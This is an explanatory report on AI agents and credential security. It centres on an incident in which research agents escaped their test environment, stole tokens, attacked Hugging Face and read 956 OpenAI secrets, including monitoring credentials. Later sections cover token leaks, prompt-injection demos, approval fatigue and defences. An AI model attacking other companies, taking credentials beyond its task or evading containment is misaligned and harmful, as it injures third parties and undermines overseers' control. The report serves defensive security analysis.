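Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces the recorded reasoning of one agent, which wrote that attacking another company with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", and continued. A few agents refused to take part, but of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

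### The 956 secrets inside OpenAI

OpenAI says the events of 19 July were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but they began with stolen key material that the attack's agents had left behind. Those agents had stolen a signing key on 13 July from the internal service that supplies software packages to OpenAI's test environments. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the key material in a part of the service's storage that anyone on the network could read. It still worked, and they used it to make themselves administrators of the service.

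The same day, agents took tokens for a build pipeline from a machine they had broken into. They then used cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets in OpenAI's secrets management service, a central store from which programs retrieve secrets. The secrets included master keys for the package service and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster that ran the test environments.

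A central store avoids many of the problems in earlier cases, such as passwords in settings files and eight copies of a key on one machine. However, it is only as restrictive as the permissions of the programs that use it. OpenAI has not published the permissions of the stolen cloud credentials, but they evidently covered far more than one service's secrets, since a package service has no obvious need for the monitoring tool's credentials.

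Those credentials are sensitive because an intruder who controls a monitoring tool may be able to hide from it, though OpenAI does not report that the agents tried this. The tool had already raised an alert at 12:03 UTC when the agents read the secrets at 14:43. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. Between reading the secrets and that response, the agents tested what their new credentials could do and changed the cloud network in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

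OpenAI later deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and it started to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage. In its report, OpenAI does not say whether it replaced all 956 secrets.

### What the agents could have done with models

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications. A poisoned model could have harmed many people who downloaded it. The finding does not cover the copying of private models, which customers also store on the platform. When Hugging Face published the finding on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI's report does not say whether the stolen signing key could have given access to private models as well as datasets.

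The report does not describe the agents accessing the weights of OpenAI's own models. It also doesn't state that investigators looked for such access and found none, so the last of the four links is neither observed nor ruled out. Escaping a test environment would not by itself have brought an agent close to its weights, because the environment carries out the agent's actions while the model can run on other machines. The agents' administrator access on 19 July was to a cluster that supported these environments. It is unknown whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to stored weights.

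An agent would also have had to move the weights out. The largest file for which OpenAI gives a size is the 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face, and a two-terabyte model is about 2,700 times larger. But the agents did move a file that size between companies without anyone stopping the transfer, and small models are no bigger.

OpenAI tightened access to the research model after the incident. By 23 July it had shut down the model family's known workloads and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. It moved the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) to restricted storage and deleted them from their original locations. It also began rekeying the checkpoints, which normally means encrypting files with new keys so the old keys no longer open them.

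Restricting the model makes sense even if nobody touched its weights, because it keeps people and other agents from running a model that attacked another company. New keys protect against someone who already holds an old one, a sensible precaution after the theft of 956 secrets. OpenAI has not said which concern led to the change. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use, so OpenAI had needed more than a week to find every running copy.

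### Warnings, detection and new credentials

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
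| 5 July | After an outage of the package service, responders found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI considered the problem fixed | It restarted the tests, and agents were online again the next day |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of its cloud identities | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

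The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the leaders of a larger investigation into the same service eight days later did not. They treated the case as a break-in to one piece of software and removed a credential that many test runs had shared. Removing it helped, but the agents soon found another way out.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which a model reads other models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before July, OpenAI monitored some training and coding work this way, but not these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is based on a test on past events, using monitors that OpenAI had improved with hindsight.

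Hugging Face detected the attack using a language model that sorts security alerts. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began to replace others as a precaution and advised all users to do the same with their tokens. One agent then reported on the message board that a token was now invalid, while another mistook the refused requests for a sign of an overloaded server and decided to wait. The agents kept the data they had already copied.

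To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face needed an AI model to read more than 17,000 log entries. Commercial models refused because the logs were full of attack code, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from going to another AI provider.

Credentials also linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

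### Ordinary weaknesses and a new kind of attacker

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and a "warning shot" for the world. It believes companies can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or moves at the pace of human attention.

*Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (Hamiel, 2026) accepts that AI is making real progress in offensive security but urges colleagues to keep a sense of proportion. Hamiel, who heads research at the security company Kudelski and sits on Black Hat's review board, wrote it two days after OpenAI's announcement, before the technical reports, but much of what they contain supports him. The agents overloaded OpenAI's package service, set off alerts and, according to Fortune (2026), failed in most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered.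 Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, Hugging Face's head of infrastructure, as saying that the agent behaved rather cautiously and marked every destructive cloud request as a simulation.

Better permissions would also have stopped the agents at several points. Trackr.live observes that after the initial break-in, nearly every step used credentials that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept, or permissions they had already granted. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) likewise blames excessive access and weak controls. Delinea sells access-management software, so this diagnosis suits its business. But the permission mistakes that Hugging Face itself disclosed support the diagnosis, as do the refusals that GPT-5.6 Sol met.

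The noise the agents made offered less protection than one might expect. An agent loses little when an attempt fails, and Hugging Face said that agents let an attacker test many more routes and replace failed attempts much faster. The alerts at OpenAI helped only once somebody understood them, which took weeks. According to Delinea, the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, much of it over a weekend.

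Chance also weakened the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the reviewers had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face was dealing with a reduced group when it cut off access the next day, so its success is weak evidence that it could have contained the full group.

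The agents had also found previously unknown flaws at both companies, so quickly patching known flaws would not have kept them out. Narrow permissions limit what an intruder gains from such a flaw, but hundreds of agents can search for a mistake in those permissions, and they need to find only one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

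OpenAI has an interest in stressing how new the threat was, since this makes missing the warnings look more excusable. But in its technical report, OpenAI concedes most of the critics' case, writing that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how quickly companies need these defences and how much room for error they have.

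The agents collected credentials because their tasks were difficult and credentials might help. Nobody had told them to steal any, and they had no use for money or for Hugging Face's source code. A company that leaves a token in public has usually had to worry about people who want to break in, but now it also has to consider agents working on something unrelated.

Agents in ordinary products are less likely to behave this way. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, its models attacked infrastructure less often, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. They are also a poor guide to how agents would behave for criminals, who would choose a model without such safeguards or try to remove them.

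## Leaked access tokens that opened private models

The leaked tokens that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 let them upload a file to Hugging Face. The same kind of token can also download private models, if its owner has access to any. Wiz's *Exposure Report* (November 2025) describes a token that an AI company had exposed on GitHub, which gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz does not report that anyone used the token to copy the models. In 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso used a leaked token to download a private Microsoft model, which is the most direct public evidence that a leaked credential can give access to model files.

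Such leaks come mostly from people publishing code, not from agents. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, an earlier study in the same series, gives a typical example. Many AI developers work in notebooks, documents that save code together with its output. A developer may load a key in the recommended way, print it while testing and then publish the notebook with the key still in the saved output.

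### What leading AI companies exposed

Wiz searched for secrets from the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. The search included public repositories belonging to the companies' employees and contributors. Wiz found at least one confirmed valid secret at 65% of the companies it searched. That is at most 32 companies, because the percentage is a share of those with a GitHub footprint, as SecurityWeek also reports, although Wiz's introduction reads as if it were a share of all 50.

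Wiz named only two of the companies. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, had exposed several keys for its own monitoring service. Some had permission to manage the company's account and list its members, which would help an attacker choose targets. ElevenLabs, which sells artificial voices, had exposed one of its own service's keys in a configuration file for MCP servers. Wiz connects this leak with "vibe coding", in which a developer lets an AI write most of the code, but does not say whether a person or an agent put the key in the file.

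A third company, which did not allow Wiz to name it, leaked a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Its employees had also exposed kels for Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs, and these keys gave access to the training data of many private models. Copying the models was possible, but Wiz does not report downloading any to test this. Wiz also doesn't describe the models, which could have been the company's main products or small experiments that nobody had deleted.

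Most of the other secrets were less related to models. SecurityWeek lists credentials for Google's APIs, the photo site Flickr and the blockchain service Infura.

A small public presence did not protect a company. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub had a leak, while another with 60 public repositories had none that Wiz could find. In the earlier study, 56% of the secrets that mattered to companies were in employees' personal repositories, which helps explain this. Wiz found exposed secrets at only about 20% of the organisations it checked in that study, but it had not searched systematically. For the Forbes companies, it deliberately looked where common scanners do not. The 65% figure therefore indicates what a determined searcher can find, and Wiz has a reason to stress it because it sells secret scanning.

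Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Many companies had no official channel for security reports. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, but Wiz does not say how many of the other secrets still worked when it published.

### Copying a model and replacing one

A Hugging Face token can do at most what its owner can do. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types:

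- A read token can download from every repository its owner can read, including the private repositories of any organisation the owner belongs to.
- A write token can also change the repositories that its owner may change.
- A fine-grained token works only for the resources its owner selects, such as a single model.

An employee who creates a read token to download one model may therefore expose every private model their employer keeps on the platform. This probably explains how a single token could open 1,000 private models.

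A thief with read access can copy a private model. The company can revoke the token afterwards, but the thief will still have the copy. Read access matters much less for an openly released model, because the thief could have obtained the same files legitimately.

Write access to an open model is more dangerous. An attacker could replace the files with an altered version, and people who trust the publisher's name would download it. The altered model might give harmful answers in situations the attacker chose. Some model files can also contain code that runs when a user loads them. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, the platform scans for such code and puts a notice on suspicious repositories. Such a scan would not detect weights trained to misbehave. The publisher can restore the original files, but then has to reach everyone who downloaded the altered ones.

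### Tokens for well-known open models

Researchers had shown both kinds of access two years before Wiz's study. In November 2023 Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed tokens and found 1,681 valid ones, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could change an organisation's repositories. The organisations included the publishers of the open models Llama 2 (Meta), Bloom (BigScience Workshop) and Pythia (EleutherAI).

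| Access | What the tokens could reach | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private models | More than 10,000 models | They downloaded a private Microsoft model |
| Changing or adding models | The accounts that publish Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia | They created a new repository named "test" in Meta's account |
| Changing datasets | 14 datasets, with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month | No test reported |

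Lanyado writes that the team was able to "steal" (his quotation marks) the 10,000 private models. The team had listed every model the tokens' owners could open, so the number measures how many a thief could have taken. The Microsoft download is stronger evidence, because a leaked token was actually used to download a private model. Lanyado does not say what the model was or how large.

The test in Meta's account showed that an outsider could publish under Meta's name. The researchers left Llama 2 alone, but Lanyado says they had full read and write permission there. An attacker with the same token could probably have replaced a model with millions of downloads.

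Lasso warned the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens the same day. Lanyado reports no sign that anyone had misused the tokens before then.

### What Hugging Face changed

The researchers could access Microsoft's model because of a token type that Hugging Face had supposedly retired. These tokens belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had stopped them from changing anything, but they could still read private models. Hugging Face removed that access after Lasso reported it.

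Hugging Face made larger changes in May 2024, when it discovered the intrusion into secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) says that the company had completely removed organisation tokens, which made it easier to trace who had done what. It had also made fine-grained tokens the default and improved its ability to find and cancel leaked tokens. It planned to retire the broader read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything they could. Its documentation still offered both older types in 2026.

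Organisations on a Team or Enterprise plan can refuse the broader tokens and require an administrator to approve each fine-grained one. According to Hugging Face, the default policy accepts all token types. An organisation that never changes it still depends on each employee to choose a narrow token.

Hugging Face also scans each upload for secrets. Its *Secrets Scanning* explains that the scanner emails the user if it confirms that a secret works. The email does not disable the secret, and users can turn these emails off. Automatic revocation is safer for the owner of a private model, but it can break a live service that relies on the token. Wiz notes that most companies connected to GitHub's scanner avoid automatic revocation for that reason.

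Truffle Security, which makes the scanner that Hugging Face uses, later searched the platform's public datasets. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 787 working Hugging Face tokens in those datasets in 2026, including 237 with write access and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation. The total can't be compared with Lasso's 1,681 because the two companies searched different material, but it does show that many tokens still escape the platform's protections.

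About 700 of the 787 tokens had already leaked elsewhere and entered a dataset when somebody collected text or code from the web. Owners accidentally uploaded another 63 themselves. When a token appears in a public repository, Hugging Face revokes it automatically only if it belongs to an Enterprise organisation. Ayrey observes that notifying the owners of other tokens helps only if they act, and that many do not. Deleting one copy may not help either, since 44% of all the working secrets he found were in more than one dataset.

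Anyone who finds another person's Hugging Face token can now revoke it through the platform, without any rights over the account. The owner gets an email and has to create a new token. A researcher in Wiz's position could disable a leaked Hugging Face token even if the company that owned it never replied.

Truffle Security only checked that the tokens worked and did not use them to open or change models. OpenAI's agents used leaked tokens in their attack, but according to Elastic Security Labs, Hugging Face's later timeline shows that the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets.

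### The xAI keys

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, exposed private models in a different way in 2025. A member of its technical staff published an API key in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian detected the key on 2 March and automatically emailed the employee, but the key still worked at the end of April, when the security researcher Philippe Caturegli drew attention to it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that it gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some were unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla.

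GitGuardian took several hours to find a suitable email address at xAI for its warning. Twelve hours after the email, xAI asked it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme. Within a few more hours, somebody had removed the repository and revoked the key without telling GitGuardian.

The key let its holder send questions to the models and receive answers. Neither GitGuardian nor KrebsOnSecurity describes a way to download the models with it, so nothing in the public record suggests that an outsider could have copied their weights. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker might "tweak" a model to serve their own purposes, but GitGuardian's technical account mentions no permission to change the models.

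An outsider who could only query the models might still have learned about unpublished work at SpaceX or Tesla, because models sometimes repeat information from their training data. GitGuardian considered this possible but did not test it. The company stopped investigating once it knew that the key worked and which models the key opened. Only xAI's records could show whether anyone else had queried the models during those two months, and xAI did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

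A second key leaked that July. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, who had earlier worked for several of Musk's companies, published a script containing an xAI key. Caturegli found that the key gave access to at least 52 models, including one created four days before the leak. The employee's repository disappeared soon after Caturegli wrote to him, but the key still worked when the article appeared. Here too, the reported access allowed someone to use the models, and the article does not mention an attacker doing so.

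### Hosted models and a laboratory's unreleased weights

Hugging Face is built to distribute models, so anyone with a valid read token can download one through an ordinary request. If a company keeps private models there and a developer publishes code containing a token that can read them, an outsider who finds the token can download the models without a separate cloud account or access to the company's network.

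Frontier laboratories have little reason to make their unreleased weights easy to download. Their customers need a model's answers, not its files, and the staff who run the model can work inside the company's infrastructure. In the xAI leak, one key gave access to about 60 private models but apparently not to their weights. Copying the weights would normally require further permissions inside the company.

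Code that handles models is also easier to steal than the models themselves. After the TanStack attack, TeamPCP advertised about five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code for up to $25,000. According to TechRadar, the group said the code dealt with training, fine-tuning and delivering models. Mistral replied that the attackers had not compromised its research and testing environments. The group had reason to exaggerate what it was selling, and Mistral had reason to play down the theft, but even the advertisement, as TechRadar describes it, did not offer model weights.

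If a laboratory's employee puts an unreleased model on a hosting service to share it with a partner, a leaked token from anyone with read access could expose the model. No frontier laboratory is known to have lost a model this way, but Truffle Security found working upload tokens in datasets published by researchers at two AI laboratories. Ayrey does not name the laboratories or say whether the tokens could also open private models.

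## Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach

In most of the earlier cases, a secret was somewhere an agent, a malicious program or a stranger could read it, and it often gave more access than its owner needed. Developers can move the secret, limit the access it gives, make it expire sooner or restrict where an agent may send it. The table applies seven such defences to those cases. Most of the entries are inferences, because nobody has rerun the attacks with the defences in place.

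| Defence | What it would probably have stopped | What it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine without secrets | The theft of production secrets in the Copilot CLI test | Nx infections through a code editor, which involved no agent |
| Broker that holds the key | Claude Code saving a password in its settings file | Agents publishing screenshots through their own GitHub access |
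| Least privilege | The Mandiant intruder creating an administrator role | The malicious TanStack releases, made by a pipeline whose job was to publish |
| Expiring tokens | The reuse of stolen Nx tokens a day later | The Mandiant intruder, who requested temporary credentials |
| Approved destinations | The upload to the researchers' server in the Copilot CLI test | The Nx uploads, which went to GitHub |
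| Human approval | Some of the Nx malware's searches, which did fail for this reason | The saved passwords, which approval itself caused |
| Scanning and revocation | The continued use of old keys in public code | A leak that is over in 28 seconds |

### An isolated machine without secrets

A developer can run the agent on a separate machine, usually a virtual one, that holds the project but none of the developer's keys. Hidden instructions or planted code may still take effect there, but the machine holds little worth stealing. For example, the code that Zhu and colleagues planted in their test projects would still have run, but there would have been no secret for it to send.

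Some projects need a secret at the start, for example to download a private package. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex has a setup phase in which it can use the network and the customer's secrets to install what the project needs. It then removes the secrets before the agent starts. By default, the agent runs without internet access.

Isolation varies in strength. Anthropic explains in its deployment guide that a container gives an agent its own view of files and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let malicious code escape the container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel and can still start quickly. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. The guide includes no estimate of how many thefts isolation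 prevents.

The sandbox built into Claude Code is easier to set up but covers less. According to Anthropic, it is off by default and restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-reading tool and any local MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the developer has changed a setting. To restrict everything, the developer has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

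Isolation protects only the secrets kept outside the agent's environment. An agent that has to test a live database or submit code needs some access, and a key the developer copies in is exposed again. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own restrictions inside a container, a malicious project can take anything in the container, including Codex's login. Jha and colleagues add that a sandbox can protect the host machine and still leave the agent free to misuse remote services with valid credentials. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July.

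### A broker that holds the key

A broker lets an agent use a service without seeing the key. The agent sends its request without a credential. The broker, a program outside the agent's environment, checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. Since the key never enters the model's context, the agent cannot save it in a settings file, print it in a log or pass it to the model provider.

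OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends this arrangement to developers who build on the company's agent service. It also warns that a central store of secrets doesn't give the same protection by itself, because once the developer loads a secret into the agent's environment, code written by the agent can read it. Under OpenAI's design, one key remains readable in that environment, but it can only be used to connect an environment to the service.

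Claude Code can hide keys on developers' own computers with a feature Anthropic calls masking. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy, which relays the commands' network traffic, replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to approved addresses. A malicious package that copied the masked variables would get placeholders.

The developer has to configure masking carefully. The proxy must decrypt traffic to find the placeholder, and Anthropic labels the decryption feature experimental. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a masked file altogether, so tools that log in with that file stop working in the sandbox. Unless the developer specifies which addresses a key is for, the proxy will insert it in requests to every approved address.

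Neither company reports a measured effect, and Jha and colleagues still list brokers as a direction for research. Even without measurements, it is clear that the main weakness of a broker is that it hides the key but still lets a misled agent use the access. Jha and colleagues describe a demonstration with an agent connected to GitHub through an MCP server. A malicious bug report in a public repository led the agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public proposal. The attacker did not need the token because the agent had permission for every step.

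A broker could prevent this only if it checked what each request would do as well as its destination. A broker also keeps many keys in one place. Anthropic counts this as an advantage because the owner has one location to protect. But a single break-in can expose every key, as it did with Hugging Face's production store.

### Least privilege in practice

Narrow permissions limit the damage whether a thief has the key or a misled agent is using it through a broker. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, can read the repository but can create and change only certain branches (separate lines of work), according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. A hidden instruction could make the agent propose harmful code, but the agent could not put that code directly into the main version.

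Microsoft gives no figures for how much this helps. The best available comparison is between two agents in the attack on Hugging Face. One found narrow credentials that got it no further, while the other found a credential that gave it access to whole clusters. Both had broken into the same kind of server, so the difference was in what the credentials permitted.

Few people know in advance exactly which permissions a task needs, and agents can also be careless in choosing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic reviewer stopped it.

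Jha and colleagues propose deriving an agent's permissions from each task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test could not also change the build pipeline. They warn that overly tight permissions stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Fixed permissions also apply equally whether a developer or a hidden instruction triggered the request, so an agent that needs to read test logs for its work can also read them for an attacker.

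### Tokens that expire

A thief can use a stolen token only until it expires. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* recommends short-lived identity tokens over stored keys for access to cloud services and internal systems. Cursor's cloud agent can obtain a signed identity token and present it to a cloud provider, so the developer doesn't have to keep a permanent cloud key in the agent's environment. The guide doesn't specify how long these tokens last.

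Suppose Noor's agent leaks her cloud credential just after the provider issues it. The credential could be a key valid for 90 days or a token valid for one hour.

| What happens after the leak | 90-day key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses it after one minute, and nobody notices | Works for almost 90 days | Works for 59 minutes |
| A thief uses it after one minute, and Noor revokes it after a week | Works for almost 7 days | Works for 59 minutes |
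| A thief first finds it after a week | Works, with 83 days left | Fails, having expired 167 hours earlier |

A thief who arrives a week late cannot use the token because it has expired. One who acts immediately still has 59 minutes to copy whatever the token gives access to. Expiry makes that thief's access about 170 times shorter than it would be with the key that Noor revokes after a week, and it works even if Noor never learns of the leak.

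Short-lived tokens therefore help most when secrets sit in public for a long time. Most of the old credentials that GitGuardian retested still worked after more than three years, while one-hour tokens would have expired on the first day. In the Nx attack, one-hour tokens would have expired by the second phase, although the malware could still have used them for its first uploads.

An attacker who controls the environment that requests tokens can request another. Cursor's agent can obtain a new identity token while it works, so malicious code in the same environment could presumably do so too, for as long as it ran there. An attacker can also use brief access to create longer-lasting access. The administrator role in the Mandiant case is an example, because a role remains after the credentials used to create it expire.

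### Approved destinations

A list of approved destinations blocks the last step of a theft, sending the secret out. GitHub's firewall for the Copilot cloud agent uses such a list. According to GitHub, the default list covers the addresses Copilot needs to work with GitHub and common sources of software packages. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The developer in the Copilot CLI test had no such sign that anything was wrong.

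Since April 2026, a company has been able to set one firewall list for all its repositories, although the default still leaves the settings to each repository (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Codex is stricter on a developer's own computer, where, according to OpenAI, its commands have no network access until the user allows it.

Such a list would probably also stop an agent from obeying the "backup" pages that Unit 42 found. It protects less against theft through a service the agent needs for its work. The Nx malware and the agents in the PixelLeak case both published their material on GitHub. A coding agent usually has to reach GitHub, so the permissions on its token matter more there than the list does.

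A single broad entry on a list of approved destinations can make the list ineffective. Cursor asks customers to approve the exact storage address where its agents upload screenshots and logs. Approving every storage address in the same Amazon region would also let agents reach storage belonging to other Amazon customers, any of whom could be the attacker. Anthropic similarly warns about approving all of GitHub. Anthropic's proxy normally checks only the destination's name, not the encrypted contents, so malicious code may be able to disguise where it is sending data.

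GitHub's firewall also leaves gaps, because it covers processes the agent starts through its command line but not MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine. GitHub says sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall and that customers should not consider it "a comprehensive security solution". It doesn't publish how often the firewall stops leaks. A list of allowed destinations also doesn't limit how much data leaves, which matters far more for model weights than for keys.

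### Human approval and how it wears off

An agent can also ask a person before it does something risky. By default, Codex asks before it edits files outside the project or runs a command that needs the network. A developer who read each request closely would notice an upload to an unknown address.

Few people keep reading that closely, because there are so many requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. They report that frustrated users turn off the restrictions, write rules that allow too much or approve commands they don't fully understand.

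Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

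Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewing model in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default in its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers may be more careful on their own computers. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, although testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even if real developers did three times as well as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the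 dangerous commands.

Automatic review avoids human fatigue, but in an earlier test the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the automatic reviewer is "arguably a regression". Review is needed even when there is no attacker. Anthropic's internal records describe one case in which an agent met a login error and began looking for other tokens without asking, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

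Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with automatic review on. This is little evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the models resisted nearly every attack even with review off, when attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

An approval can cover more than the user realises. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers ran live ransomware through an agent skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it kept permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections, with no further prompts. Jha and colleagues point out that a command or file may also change after a person approves it but before it runs.

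### Scanning and revocation

Scanners look for secrets in code, ideally before anyone publishes it. GitHub says its Copilot cloud agent checks the code it writes for security problems, including hardcoded secrets, and tries to fix them before completing a proposed change. GitHub gives no figure for how many secrets this catches. Scanners can miss ordinary passwords, which have no distinctive format, as they did in Apiiro's study.

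Software that already knows a secret's value can redact it without recognising its format. Cursor, for example, lets customers store a key as a "runtime secret" and replaces its value with a placeholder in the agent's tool results, transcripts and commits. This prevents many accidental copies, but the key is still an environment variable, so a program that the agent runs can read it.

Once a secret is public, only revoking it reliably ends its use. Copies may survive elsewhere, even inside somebody else's trained model, where a developer has no practical way to delete them. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which commercial code-completion tools reproduced thousands of credentials from their training code, and at least two of those credentials still worked.

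In the Nx case, GitHub's mass revocation disabled most of the stolen tokens, but only after the second phase was over. Owners can revoke a token quickly only if they know it has leaked, and logs help them find out. According to OpenAI, Codex can export a record of prompts, approvals, tool results, and allowed or refused network requests. Companies have to protect these records too, since a command's output may contain a secret.

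### What researchers have not tested

In a November 2026 survey drawing on 142 studies, Jha and colleagues found large gaps in the evidence for these defences. One gap concerns temporary output. Scanners examine stored files, but an agent can also expose a key in a debugging message that enters the model's context and is never saved in a form a scanner could check. Chen and colleagues had found that such messages caused most of the accidental problems in agent skills, so keys are probably often exposed this way.

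There is also no benchmark for how often agents leak secrets in realistic development environments and build pipelines. Without one, vendors cannot show how much a broker or scanner reduces the leak rate, and customers cannot compare products. Anthropic's study examined the narrower question of whether testers and a model would refuse an obviously dangerous command.

Researchers have mostly studied sandboxes, network rules and access controls separately, with different assumptions about the attacker. Separate studies can miss failures that arise from a combination of steps. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent was allowed to read the private repository and to open a public proposal, so testing either permission alone would not have revealed the problem. Jha and colleagues suggest tracking data from its source to its destination, but models paraphrase and combine what they read, and this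 can remove the label that marks text as private.

They also call for a shared benchmark, with realistic coding tasks, build pipelines and cloud services, that covers accidents as well as attacks. It would report results separately for each level of autonomy, because a defence that works when a person checks every change may fail when the agent runs unattended. Researchers would have to repeat the tests for each new model, since an update can change how an agent uses its tools and permissions even when the developer's settings stay the same.

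## Protecting model weights after a credential is stolen

Laboratories cannot count on keeping every credential from intruders, so to protect model weights they have to plan for an intruder who already holds a working password or token. Defences on developers' machines make theft less likely, but in May 2026 an attacker still took credentials from OpenAI's code repositories, and in July OpenAI's own agents read 956 secrets in its cloud.

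The most detailed public plan of this kind is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of security to match each class. The report draws on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

The 38 methods fall into nine categories, one of which is the misuse of existing credentials. This category covers tricking an employee, guessing a password, finding a credential left exposed, and using limited access to obtain more. A stolen credential can give direct access to the weights or be one step in a longer attack. Other categories include software flaws, supply chain attacks, bribery and physical break-ins. Each can provide a separate route to the weights, so strong protection against one does not make up for a gap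 in another.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Assumed resources for one operation | Main additions for access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
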